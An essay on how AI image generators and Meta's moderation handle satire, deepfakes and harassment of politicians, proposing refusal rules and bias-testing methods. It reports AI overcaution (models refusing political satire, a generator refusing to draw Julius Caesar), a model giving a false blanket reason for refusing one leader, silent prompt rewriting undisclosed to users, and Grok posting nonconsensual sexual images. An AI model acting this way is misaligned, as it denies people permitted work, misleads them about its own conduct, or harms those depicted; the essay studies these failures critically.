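Some harassment consists entirely of images that would each be acceptable on their own. Suppose a man asks an image generator for a cartoon of Venn as a clown. Any sensible policy allows it. He then makes a similar one every morning for a year, posts each under her latest message, and sends copies to her daughter. By spring, Venn dreads opening her phone.

The law already recognises this pattern. In England and Wales, harassment requires a "course of conduct", which for a single victim means at least two occasions. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the defendant had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages over two years, making new accounts whenever she blocked him. Some of the messages were as ordinary as a morning greeting and, read alone, would not explain her fear. The US Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the state hadn't shown that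 he was at least reckless about whether his words were threatening.

Making many degrading pictures of the same politician isn't harassment in itself. Nast's drawings of Tweed and Philipon's pears were relentless, but they addressed the public and responded to what their targets kept doing. Repetition becomes harassment when the pictures are sent to the target herself rather than to others, when they continue after she has asked for them to stop, or when they extend to her family and home. A minister has to accept more of this than a town councillor, who may have no staff to open her messages. It also matters whether the pictures come with threats. Month after month, the Dutch page gave an audience of hundreds of thousands a day new reasons to hate Timmermans, and some of them responded by talking about hanging.

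A model that judges each request separately will miss nearly all of this. The man can start a new conversation every morning, and the model may have no record of the clown picture it made yesterday. A provider could count how often an account asks for the same person, but the count would also flag a cartoonist who draws Venn every week for a newspaper, and it would miss four hundred people who each made one picture after someone told them to. A high count is still a useful reason for a human to review the account, especially when the person in the pictures is not a public figure. But it can't show where the pictures were sent, which is mostly what separates a weekly cartoon from harassment.

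## What social media platforms remove

A platform can often see whether someone posted clown pictures of a politician on his own page or sent them to her daughter, so its rules can depend on where a picture appears and who complains about it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is the easiest company to study because an outside panel called the Oversight Board reviews its decisions on individual posts and publishes the reasons for its rulings. Meta funds the Board and must obey its rulings on those posts, but it can reject the Board's recommendations about the company's rules.

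X's ban on nonconsensual sexual images did little to stop them in December 2025, when Grok was posting them from its own account on X.

### A minister and a town councillor

Meta protects public figures less than private people so that users can criticise them. Facebook's *Attacks on Public Figures* (2021), a policy proposal, acknowledged that this approach could expose public figures to content that sexualised them or attacked their appearance. The company wanted to add protection without censoring political commentary. The table shows how the current rules in Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy treat five kinds of picture. "Allowed" means only that this policy doesn't forbid the picture.

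| Picture | Venn, a minister | A private adult |
|---|---|---|
| A derogatory sexual picture, drawn or digitally made | Removed | Removed |
| Her head on a rat's body | Allowed | Removed |
| A photograph altered to draw attention to her nose | Allowed | Removed |
| A picture captioned "too ugly to look at" | Removed only if someone purposefully exposes her to it, for instance by tagging her | Removed |
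| An altered picture that is merely unwelcome | Allowed | Removed if she reports it |

Another clause lets Meta remove content "sexualizing a public figure" once that person confirms it is unwanted. Venn could use this clause against the ink drawing of her in bed with the pipeline executive, even though the drawing makes a political point.

Meta's definition of a public figure covers national and state officials, candidates for those offices, people with more than a million followers, and people who receive substantial news coverage. Most town councillors are none of these, so they get much of the protection that private people get. This helps councillors with no staff to read their messages, but it also shields local officials from ridicule. The European Court of Human Rights protected the Portuguese cartoons of a mayor as a donkey, but they would probably break Meta's rule against comparing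 private people to "inferior" animals unless the mayor received substantial news coverage.

Meta's policy also forbids some crude satire of ministers, because it bans degrading content that shows anyone defecating. The policy exempts people who died before 1900, so Daumier's *Gargantua* could stay on Facebook, but a new version with Venn on the commode would break the rule as written.

Public figures get the same protection as everyone else from attacks based on race, religion and similar characteristics. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* bans comparing Black people to apes or Jewish people to rats. On that wording, Meta should remove the clip of the Obamas as apes and the picture of Venn among rats in religious dress, but can leave up a picture of her alone as a rat in a minister's suit. This rule is better than banning all animal comparisons because it separates contempt for one politician from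 contempt for a group.

### Two nudes and a disputed phrase

The Oversight Board's main ruling on sexual deepfakes is *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). It concerned two posts, and the Board named neither woman. In the first, an Instagram account that shared only AI images of Indian women posted a nude that resembled an Indian public figure. A user reported it as pornography. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it automatically, and later closed the user's appeal the same way. Meta removed the picture only after the Board took up the case.

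The second post, in a Facebook group for AI art, showed a man groping a nude woman who resembled an American public figure. The caption named her. Meta's software removed it automatically because staff had already reviewed an identical picture and added it to a matching bank, a store of digital fingerprints that the software uses to find copies. Meta had added that picture partly because of news reports about it. The Indian woman's picture had attracted no such reports, and Meta added it to the bank only after the Board asked why it wasn't there. Most victims will never be in the news, so the Board warned Meta not to rely too heavily on the press.

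The Board decided that both pictures broke Meta's ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop", but it disliked the phrase. "Photoshop" suggests editing by hand, while many of these pictures are now AI-generated. "Derogatory" focuses on whether a picture is insulting, when the wrong is that the woman didn't agree to it. The man who posted the American picture told the Board that he had wanted to entertain people, not to degrade anyone, but his intent would be irrelevant under a rule about consent.

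The Board also thought the ban was in the wrong place. Meta had put it under bullying, where few people would look for it. The RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims get such pictures removed, told the Board it had never heard of the rule. The Board made four recommendations:

- move the ban into Meta's policy on adult sexual exploitation;
- replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual";
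- replace "photoshop" with a broader term;
- treat evidence that a sexual picture is AI-made or manipulated as a sign that the person in it did not consent.

The Oversight Board rejected labels as a remedy for degrading images because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing them, not only from believing they are real. The Board takes a different approach to deception. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), it asked Meta for better labels and a separate set of rules on AI content.

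### What Meta changed

In its *Explicit AI Images Bundle* (2024), Meta fully accepted one recommendation, to replace the word "photoshop", and the rule now covers "drawings or digitally created/altered content". Meta kept the word "derogatory" and left the ban under its bullying policy.

Meta had two objections to the new wording. The existing ban applies without any evidence about consent, and Meta feared that the new wording would require such evidence and so lead it to remove less. It also said that some sexualised political commentary isn't exploitative, and that the heavier penalties for exploitation might be excessive for it. The second objection is a good one, since a cartoonist who draws Venn in bed with the executive shouldn't get the same penalty as someone who posts a nude of her. The first is weaker, because Meta could presume that a realistic AI nude is non-consensual, as the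 Board had suggested.

In October 2025 Meta added AI-generated pictures to its rule on intimate images. Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy sets three conditions for removal: the picture must be non-commercial and come from a private setting; the person must be nude, nearly nude or in a sexual situation; and there must be a sign that the person did not consent, such as a vengeful caption, a news report or the person's own complaint. The first condition fits leaked photographs better than generated pictures, which have no real setting.

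A case from June 2026 exposed a problem with the third condition. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerned an eight-second clip, posted on Instagram, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear briefly visible. Someone reported that the clip was an AI impersonation of a friend. Meta restricted it to adults but left it up, explaining that nothing indicated the woman was "a real person", since she hadn't reported it herself. Meta expected her to report the clip even though she had already closed her Instagram account.

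The Board ordered Meta to remove the clip and called AI-generated sexual impersonation "non-consensual by default". It recommended letting users name trusted friends or relatives to report such images for them. It rejected software that would search for a person's face because facial recognition creates risks of surveillance and bias. Meta applies the same consent test to public figures and private people, but the Board observed that public figures have better ways to get a report noticed. For example, a minister's office can call Meta, or a newspaper may write about the image.

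In its 2024 case, the Board also heard that explicit nudity is too narrow a measure of harm. The human rights group Witness gave the example of a deepfake of a Bangladeshi politician in a bikini, which a global rule against nudity would miss. The image could seriously harm her in Bangladesh even if a moderator elsewhere saw nothing wrong with it.

The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argues that fabricating someone's likeness without permission is a separate harm from sexualising them. This is persuasive when a stranger uses a private woman's face. But if the argument applied to politicians without limit, the puppet cartoon would need Venn's permission.

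### When satire excuses a post

Meta allows some posts that would otherwise break its rules if they are satirical. The post must mock the offending element itself or attribute it to someone else in order to mock or criticise them. In July 2023 an Instagram user posted an invented conversation in which a fictional account praised the Ku Klux Klan and Elon Musk answered, "Looking into this". The user was criticising Musk for engaging with extremists. Meta removed the post for its references to Hitler and the Klan, and restored it after the Oversight Board intervened. The Board's *Elon Musk Satire* treats the mistaken removal as evidence that Meta is bad at recognising satire.

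Users once had no way of knowing that Facebook made an exception for satire. In its decision on the "Two Buttons" meme, the Oversight Board told Facebook to publish the exception, let users invoke it when they appeal, and give moderators time to consult colleagues who know the local politics. Meta has published the exception. It also reported that it had improved how moderators assess satire, but the Board could not verify this because Meta released no details.

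Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity* has a stricter satire allowance, under which satirical nudity can stay up only if it is labelled and shown only to adults. Meta lists this allowance among the rules that need extra context to enforce, so an automated filter is unlikely to apply it. The bullying policy is the one that covers sexualised pictures of politicians, but it has no satire allowance. A cartoon of Venn as the emperor with no clothes might therefore be allowed under the nudity policy, but the bullying policy's ban on derogatory sexual drawings might still bring it down.

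That gap limits satirists somewhat, but it also prevents a loophole. A man who posts a nude of Venn to mock her has, on a literal reading, attributed nudity to someone in order to mock them, so he could invoke the allowance if it covered bullying too.

Meta's nudity policy is also stricter about AI images than paintings. Meta lets adults see a photograph of a painted sex scene but removes a digital image of the same scene, even if it looks nothing like a photograph. So under this policy, Brett Murray's *The Spear* could appear with a label, but an AI-generated copy would need the satire allowance.

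Moderators also remove satire that breaks no rule. In August 2024 a Facebook user put the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz on the poster for the film *Dumb and Dumber*, showing the two leads pinching each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the picture as derogatory sexualised photoshop, then restored it when the Oversight Board asked. The Star's *Facebook should keep up satirical Harris-Walz nipple-pinching post, oversight board says* (2024) reported that Meta blamed human error. The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* called the post a "commonplace satirical image" and warned that such removals make it harder to criticise candidates during an election. But Meta explained that pinching through clothing isn't sexual activity. That reasoning didn't depend on the post being satire, so a more explicit joke with a better political point might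 have stayed down.

### What only the host knows

In the 2024 nudes case, Meta used the first account's name and hashtags, and the group where the second picture appeared, as evidence that the pictures were AI-made. It also concluded from the captions and hashtags that their purpose was "sexual rather than artistic". None of this information was available to whatever program generated the pictures.

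Surrounding posts can be just as informative. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) describes a Facebook album that opened with an apparently AI-made clip of a Labour politician excusing rape by refugees. The caption accused her of tax evasion without evidence, and another video in the album seemed to have faked audio of a protester. The platform hosting the album could see that it was a collection of accusations, whereas an AI provider asked to generate the first clip alone would have seen only a request to show a politician saying something outrageous.

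Audience reactions can be hard to interpret. In November 2025 a Hungarian Facebook page posted an apparently AI-made video of Péter Magyar, then the main opposition leader, raging about automated campaign calls. It had more than 100,000 views and over 3,000 reactions, more than 1,400 of them "laughing", according to the Oversight Board (2026). Meta said it left the video up without a label partly because the video seemed meant as comedy (*AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician*, 2026). The laughing reactions support that reading, but people also laugh at humiliating nudes. The Board never ruled on the case because the user deleted the video (Oversight Board, *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026).

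### Refusing first or removing later

For sexual images, removal comes too late. The Board thought even a 48-hour wait for review could be harmful. The American Sunlight Project told the Board that a deepfake of a candidate could get hundreds of thousands of views and reach the national press in that time. A matching bank catches copies of a known picture, but anyone with a generator can make a new one that isn't in the bank. If a provider refuses to make the nude of Venn, there is no image to find, report or match.

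The argument against refusing to generate an image in the first place is that it silences speech nobody has seen. Philipon could defend in court his drawing of Louis-Philippe as a mason, and the public could judge it, because he had printed it. The Harris and Walz poster survived for a similar reason. Its owner could appeal, the Board could review it, and Meta had to explain its decision. If a generator had refused to make the poster, there would have been no picture to restore and probably no public record of the mistake.

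Each argument is right about a different picture. A provider that wrongly refuses to make a realistic nude of a politician deprives the public of very little, while one that wrongly makes it does harm that no takedown fully repairs. For the puppet cartoon, wrongly refusing is the worse mistake. If someone later uses the cartoon to harass Venn's daughter, a platform can remove those posts and leave the cartoon up elsewhere.

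A provider should therefore copy only some of a platform's rules. It should ban sexualised pictures of real people, and it can enforce that ban more confidently than Meta can. Meta has to work out whether a picture is AI-made before treating that as a sign of missing consent, while a provider already knows that its own pictures are. The provider would sometimes refuse a woman who wanted such a picture of herself, which is a real drawback but doesn't affect political satire. It should also ban pictures that dehumanise people for their race or religion, because the evidence is usually in the picture.

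Rules that depend on tagging, repeated contact or a complaint from the target don't transfer to image generation, because the provider would have to guess who will receive the picture and whether they will mind. If it guessed cautiously, it would give Venn the protection Meta reserves for private people and refuse to draw her as a rat in a minister's suit.

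## How a model could tell satire from abuse

Companies and their users have backed four ways to decide which pictures of a politician like Clara Venn an image generator should make. The generator can refuse to depict any real person, make whatever the law allows, leave out people who have asked not to appear, or judge each request by what the picture would show. Most companies mix these approaches, but the strengths and weaknesses of each are easier to see separately.

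### Four procedures and who holds them

OpenAI refused to depict public figures until March 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) compared the policies of four image generators and found that only ChatGPT Plus banned pictures of politicians. Midjourney adopted a narrower ban, on images of Biden and Trump, before that year's US election, according to PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump*. Its chief executive, David Holz, said he didn't want to spend all of his time "trying to police political speech".

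Holz's reason is a good one. A company that refuses to depict any politician doesn't have to decide what counts as satire, and nobody can accuse it of shielding one party. The ban also stops a nude of Venn that a nudity filter would have missed. But political satire has to depict politicians, and the ban blocks the puppet cartoon of Venn along with the nude. It is also harder to apply than it sounds. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported that Microsoft's generator refused to draw even Julius Caesar and Marcus Aurelius.

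Users who have just had a joke refused tend to want the law to be the only limit. In the OpenAI forum thread *Increasing censorship of images and prompts*, one user wanted Joe Biden crossed with Mr Magoo, a short-sighted cartoon character, and Donald Trump crossed with Baby Huey, a giant duckling. He couldn't get either picture, cancelled his subscription and asked for guidelines that ban only what is illegal. xAI is the company that has come closest to this view, though its rules always banned some lawful images. There is a democratic case for letting legislators and judges draw the line, because legislators answer to voters and judges hear both sides in public, while a company's policy team does neither.

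Laws on images are an incomplete guide for a generator because they mostly govern publishing, which happens after an image is made. US federal law lets someone generate a nude image of a politician and keep it, so a provider that followed only that law would allow such requests. The provider would also have to choose which country's law to follow, since a joke that is legal in Canada can lead to an arrest in Indonesia.

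With OpenAI's opt-out list, staff don't have to decide who is important enough to protect, and Venn knows better than any employee which pictures she can live with. But the list also lets her veto her critics' images. A list that covered only photorealistic images would be much easier to defend. Venn could use it to stop the faked bribe image while cartoonists kept drawing the puppet. It still wouldn't help a councillor who had never heard of it, so it works better alongside other rules than in place of them.

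The written policies of OpenAI, SpaceXSI and Anthropic mostly judge requests by their features. Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* described OpenAI's 2025 change as a move from "blanket refusals" to a more precise approach. Judging by features is the only procedure that can treat the puppet and the nude differently without waiting for a law or for Venn's signature. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the features and a model has to recognise them. Chief Justice Rehnquist's doubts about any standard of outrageousness would also apply if a model judged whether a picture was outrageous, or witty enough. The version below therefore relies as far as possible on features a model can look for in a picture, such as nudity, realism, religious dress or a weapon.

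### Sexual and nude pictures

The model first checks whether the picture would show a real person nude or in a sexual situation. If so, it refuses to make a photorealistic picture or one based on an uploaded photograph, whatever reason the user gives. It makes a drawing of this kind of scene only if the request contains a claim about the politician's public conduct that can be stated without mentioning sex or bodies, and it keeps the drawing non-explicit.

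The premise is that public office gives nobody a right to use a politician's body, and that a realistic nude harms her even when every viewer knows it is fake. Another reason to ban sexual edits of uploaded images is that the model often can't tell whether a portrait shows a minister or the user's colleague, and even a pencil sketch can still harm the colleague.

This step forbids some real satire, including an amateur's version of *South Park*'s naked Trump. The reply is that the amateur can still make the point in a drawing, while an exception for satire would require the model to believe anyone who called their request satire. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model shouldn't write a recruiting pamphlet for Islamic State, even with a disclaimer that it doesn't endorse the contents.

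The opposite objection is that the rule for drawings is too generous, because a man who wants a sexual picture of Venn can attach a sentence about the gas industry to it. The drawing still has to be inexplicit, so he would get two cartoon figures under a blanket. A provider that finds people abusing even this rule could refuse all sexual drawings, but it would then also refuse the picture of Venn in bed with the pipeline executive, which is fair comment on her work.

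### Believable pictures of damaging events

Next, the model checks whether the picture would look like a photograph of a plausible event that would damage Venn if people believed it. If so, it declines to make the photograph and offers a drawing instead. This approach assumes that viewers treat a photograph as evidence and that any caption explaining the joke can disappear when someone copies the file.

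The model can refuse to generate a realistic image of Venn's arrest without establishing whether the arrest happened or whether Venn is guilty. Police may have arrested Venn this morning, long after the model's training ended, but a generated photograph would still be a fake record of the arrest, with invented officers in an invented street. A news site can use a real photograph or a sketch instead.

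Labels are a more serious alternative. In September 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a realistic fake video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to excuse rape by refugees, because the video was hate speech. If it had only been misinformation, most members would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. One minority thought that label was too strict, and another wanted the video removed. The majority's approach makes sense for a platform, which can keep a label beside the post. A model provider can't do that, but it can offer a drawing instead, an option Meta doesn't have once someone has posted a video.

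This check doesn't cover flattering fakes, such as an image of Venn comforting a pipeline worker's widow. A provider ought to catch those under a general rule against deception, which can apply to both flattery and accusation.

The model also has to predict what people will find plausible, and it will sometimes be wrong. When the prediction is uncertain, it should default to a drawing rather than a photorealistic image, because satire seldom needs photorealism as much as forgery does.

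### Dehumanisation and threats

The model then looks for pictures that present a race, religion or similar group as less than human, or that threaten violence. The premise is that such pictures harm people other than the politician or put her in danger, and that critics can attack her decisions without them.

To detect group insults, the model can check whether the picture would still insult a group with the politician removed, and refuse if it would. A swarm of rats in religious dress insults the religion even without Venn in it, but removing her from a drawing of a snail with a minister's face leaves only a snail. This check misses the clip of the Obamas as apes, where the insult depends on the race of the people shown, so the model must also recognize comparisons with a racist history.

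Even careful judges disagree about some cases. Most of the Oversight Board thought the councillor's clip accused refugees as a group of committing sexual crimes, while a minority thought it targeted her supposed opinions. Imagining the clip with an unknown speaker supports the majority's view, because the sentence about refugees would be just as hateful.

Satirists object that they have to show bigotry to mock it. A cartoonist might ask for a drawing of Venn's opponent hanging the poster of the rats outside a polling station. The model can make that drawing because the picture shows whose poster it is. It will refuse if the cartoonist asks for only the poster and trusts readers to notice the irony. That is a real loss, but those readers may never have heard of the cartoonist, and some will like the poster.

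To screen out threats, the model refuses realistic violence against a recognisable person and any picture that puts an attacker at that person's home. It would still allow Daumier's cartoon of workers hanging a giant pear. The government of Philipon's day would have objected to that cartoon, but refusing every symbolic execution would rule out a good deal of political cartooning. The picture of Frans Timmermans in handcuffs falls under the check for believable events instead.

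### Everything else

If none of the earlier grounds for refusal applies, the model makes the image without assessing whether the joke is funny, fair or even satire. This assumes that a refusal needs a reason other than bad taste.

The model needs to find a critical point only in sexual drawings, where the risk to the person shown is greater. In other images, it can look for particular kinds of abuse and leave readers to judge the quality of the satire. Someone could fairly complain that this procedure hardly looks for satire, since it lets a user have "ugly" scrawled across Venn's portrait. But requiring a critical point in every image would block many harmless jokes.

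This tolerance applies only to public figures. When the target is a private person, or an unidentified face in an upload, humiliation is enough reason to refuse. So the model has to decide who counts as a public figure, which Jang hoped to avoid. Erring towards caution does fairly little harm. If the model mistakes a town councillor for a private person, it will refuse some crude cartoons of her, but residents can still ask for one about her vote.

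### Eight requests through four procedures

The table applies each procedure alone to eight requests about Venn. The column on legality assumes US federal law and a user who hasn't mentioned publishing the picture. The answers for the opt-out list assume that Venn hasn't signed up. If she has, all eight become "refuse".

| Request | Refuse all real people | Allow all but the illegal | Opt-out list | Judge by features |
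|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crude cartoon of Venn on a commode, swallowing donors' money and excreting pipeline permits | Refuse | Make | Make | Make |
| A photorealistic picture of police leading her away in handcuffs | Refuse | Make, though publishing it could be defamation | Make | Refuse the photograph; offer a cartoon about the donations |
| An ink drawing of her as the emperor with no clothes, with gas executives admiring her robe | Refuse | Make | Make | Make, without explicit detail |
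| Her uploaded official portrait, with her head moved to a puppet's body | Refuse | Make | Make | Make |
| The same portrait, edited into a nude | Refuse | Make; refuse in England and Wales, where creating it is a crime | Make | Refuse |
| A cartoon of her among rats in the dress of her religion | Refuse | Make | Make | Refuse; offer her alone as a rat in a minister's suit |
| A photorealistic picture of her riding a pipeline like a rodeo bull | Refuse | Make | Make | Make |
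| "Satire of Clara Venn on her knees", with no further detail | Refuse | Make | Make | Draw her clothed, or ask what she is kneeling to |

Three of the columns barely change from one row to the next. The ban on real people and the opt-out list depend on who is in the picture, and the law depends mostly on what somebody does with it afterwards, so none of the three does much to distinguish the commode image from the nude.

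The features column also has weak spots. The model can recognize the emperor drawing as satire only if it sees that Venn's nakedness stands for vanity, which is easy with such a famous story but harder with a new metaphor. The puppet edit is safe only because the model knows that the portrait shows a minister. If the user had uploaded an unnamed woman's face, the model would have less reason to assume that she had to put up with being mocked.

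### What the mistakes cost

No filter applies such rules perfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that a generator receives 100,000 requests for pictures of politicians and that 2 per cent are abusive. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 3 per cent of the rest. It therefore stops 1,900 abusive requests, misses 100 and refuses 2,940 legitimate ones. About three in five refusals are mistakes, because legitimate requests outnumber abusive ones by 49 to 1.

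The average also hides differences between users, because a filter seldom mistakes a flattering portrait for abuse. If 10,000 of the legitimate requests are for mocking cartoons, and these account for 2,000 of the wrongful refusals, the filter refuses 20 per cent of satirists' requests and about 1 per cent of everyone else's. Cheng and colleagues designed all 4,600 harmless prompts in their benchmark to look risky, which is a sensible way to find such errors.

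Whether the filter is too strict depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *c* be the number of wrongful refusals that would together be as bad as one abusive image. If the model estimates that a request has probability *p* of being abusive, it should refuse when *p* × *c* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* > 1/(1 + *c*).

For a crude cartoon, *c* might be 3, because letting through an unfair drawing of Venn is worse than refusing a fair one, but not much worse, since she can answer it and a platform can remove it. The model should refuse only if its estimated probability of abuse is above 25 per cent. For a realistic nude, *c* might be 200, because removing the image doesn't undo the harm, and the threshold falls to about 0.5 per cent.

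The next table compares the filter above with a more lenient setting and a stricter one. Each wrongful refusal counts as 1 and each missed abusive image counts as *c*.

| Setting | Abusive images missed | Legitimate requests refused | Total cost if *c* = 3 | Total cost if *c* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 400 | 490 | 1,690 | 80,490 |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 3% | 100 | 2,940 | 3,240 | 22,940 |
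| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 10% | 20 | 9,800 | 9,860 | 13,800 |

The lenient setting gives the lowest loss for cartoons and the strict one for nudes. Someone who finds 200 too high can lower it to about 86 before the strict setting stops being the best choice. The lenient setting is best when *c* is below about 8.

A provider that uses one threshold for all requests will either refuse too much satire or allow too much sexual abuse. With separate thresholds, it can apply the strict filter only to sexual requests, which are also much less likely to be legitimate. If 950 of every 1,000 requests for a realistic nude of a minister are abusive, refusing all of them turns away 50 people who might have had a good reason to want the picture, but it doesn't block a cartoon of the minister as a puppet.

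The formula doesn't supply the value of *c*. Venn would set it higher than a cartoonist would, and neither is neutral. A provider could at least publish the value it uses, so that people could debate it without having to infer it from refusals.

### What a model can do besides refuse

A refusal is often unnecessary because the user wants something acceptable but has asked for it in an unacceptable form. OpenAI tells its models to decline prohibited help but suggest other ways to reach a permissible goal. In its example, a man wants to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should refuse to help forge the signature and explain how to appeal the insurer's decision.

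A model could likewise draw the fake arrest instead of imitating a photograph, but a cartoon of Venn in handcuffs would still accuse her of a crime. A better substitute keeps to what she did. It could replace the handcuffs with a pair of bracelets carrying the donors' logos, which criticises the donations without inventing an arrest.

When a sexual request makes a political point, the model can keep the point and drop the nudity. If someone asks for a photorealistic image of Venn as the emperor with no clothes, the model can offer to show her parading in a transparent raincoat over a business suit while the executives praise her invisible gown. A request for a plain nude makes no political point, so the model should refuse it.

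OpenAI's test results fit this difference. Prompts designed to provoke violations led to a safe picture far more often when they were political than when they were sexual, but some of the political prompts may have failed to provoke anything.

Substitution becomes a problem when the user doesn't know about it. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) found that OpenAI automatically rewrote requests before passing them to its DALL·E 3 generator. Every original prompt named a politician, but only 1 per cent of the rewritten ones did. A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a request for an unnamed "Caucasian male politician". Developers could read the new wording in the data returned with the picture, but the picture itself contained no explanation. A satirist can't use a picture that doesn't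 look like its target, so the model should state what it changed. The user can then accept the picture, rephrase the request or draw it by hand.

The model can also ask one question, but OpenAI's Model Spec forbids asking users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. That seems wise, because anyone who wants the image knows to answer yes to "Is this satire?", and the question doesn't help honest users. The Spec similarly rules out tailoring political persuasion to a user who asks for it, because anyone could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate.

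"What is she kneeling to?" is a better question because the answer changes the picture. If the user answers "a gas pump", the model draws Venn praying to a gas pump. If the answer is sexual, the model applies its rule on sexual pictures. In both cases, it judges the picture, not the user's sincerity. One question is enough, since users shouldn't have to justify themselves to get a cartoon.

### Testing for even treatment by swapping names

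A rule can be worded fairly and still protect one party's politicians better than another's. The usual way to check is to send the same request repeatedly, changing only the name. In 2023, Brookings' *The politics of AI* used an early version of this method to check a claim of bias in how ChatGPT answered "Write a poem about [President's Name]".

For cartoons, a tester would request the puppet, the snail and the commode, each with politicians of both sexes from rival parties. The politicians need to be about equally famous, hold similar offices and have similar records. If Venn took donations and her rival didn't, the puppet cartoon makes a fair point about her and a false one about him, so a difference in refusals wouldn't show bias. Invented politicians with identical records would solve that problem, but a filter that reacts to real names wouldn't react to theirs, so a thorough test uses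 both real and invented politicians.

No test of this kind has been published for mocking pictures, so the nearest evidence about satire comes from text. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models with requests for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places, each repeated five times. The models refused 14 per cent of the requests about places that don't enforce laws against political criticism, such as Britain and Chile, and 34 per cent of those about places that do, such as Thailand and Turkey. The requests came from Australia, where none of those laws applied.

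Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once explaining that it couldn't criticise him "or any other political leader" in a protest. But it made all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who asked only about Xi would have thought the rule applied to every leader, and would have had to try other names to find out that it didn't.

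The study is limited because it compared countries rather than parties, ran in March 2026 on models that now have successors, and switched off the cloud companies' extra filters. Its figures for individual models also call for caution, because the report states that Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests but elsewhere gives it a 25 per cent refusal rate for Taiwan. The overall gap is too large for such errors to explain.

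Greene and colleagues came closest to testing whether image generators can tell satire from abuse. They turned news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts, sometimes putting one politician's name into a headline about another, and sent them to three services every week for 18 weeks. OpenAI blocked 17 per cent of the requests, Stability AI 15 per cent and StarryAI none. Only two of the eight politicians were Republicans and only one was a woman, so the study can't separate the effects of party and sex. The prompts also described news photographs rather than jokes.

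Refusals can vary with a prompt's wording and with the date. When OpenAI blocked one wording of a prompt, it blocked a close paraphrase only 25 per cent of the time. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the election, then blocked about 64 per cent of the same prompts. A screenshot that shows a model generating a mocking image of Trump and refusing one of Harris is therefore very weak evidence of political bias. To distinguish reliably between refusal rates of 10 and 15 per cent, a tester needs roughly 700 independent requests for each side, in varied wordings and within the same few days.

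Names can also change a picture for reasons unrelated to politics. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes a test of three generators that used the same four neutral prompts for every German candidate from the main democratic parties in the 2024 European election. The generators often confused names with concepts. A generator might draw a minister named Fox with a tail, for example, and a careless tester would record the image as an insult.

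Scoring can introduce bias of its own. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reported that its software for detecting refusals was more likely to label an answer a refusal if it was about Trump than if it was about Biden, so it replaced the two names with "A" and "B" before scoring. A tester can't hide a face in a picture as easily, but can have people from both parties score each picture.

The scorers should also separate full refusals, partial refusals and compliance, as *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) does. Otherwise a model could draw a harsh cartoon of one minister and a gentle one of another, and score the same for both. The Oversight Board's researchers counted a limerick that contained no criticism as a refusal, and scorers should treat a cartoon that contains no criticism the same way.

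There is some evidence that models treat men and women differently. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) reports on requests for false stories about British members of parliament. Among the three models that refused often, refusals were most common for stories about Labour women and least common for stories about Conservative men. Refusing to write disinformation is correct, so the fault is that the models refused too few of the requests about Conservative men. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), models refused men's jokes about women more often than women's jokes about men.

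Such a gap between the sexes isn't always unfair, since an insult like the Portuguese sow's garter belt works differently on a woman. A model has no such reason to treat men and women differently with the puppet or the snail. It should refuse to make a realistic nude of a politician of either sex, and testers should include male politicians, because a filter trained mostly on abuse of women may miss nudes of men.

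A model's response can depend on who is asking as well as who is being mocked. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models declined the same political question more often when the description of the user suggested a conservative. A tester should therefore send the puppet request from two accounts, one with a history that looks left-wing and one with a history that looks right-wing. If only one account gets the cartoon, the generator is treating users unequally, even if it protects every minister equally.
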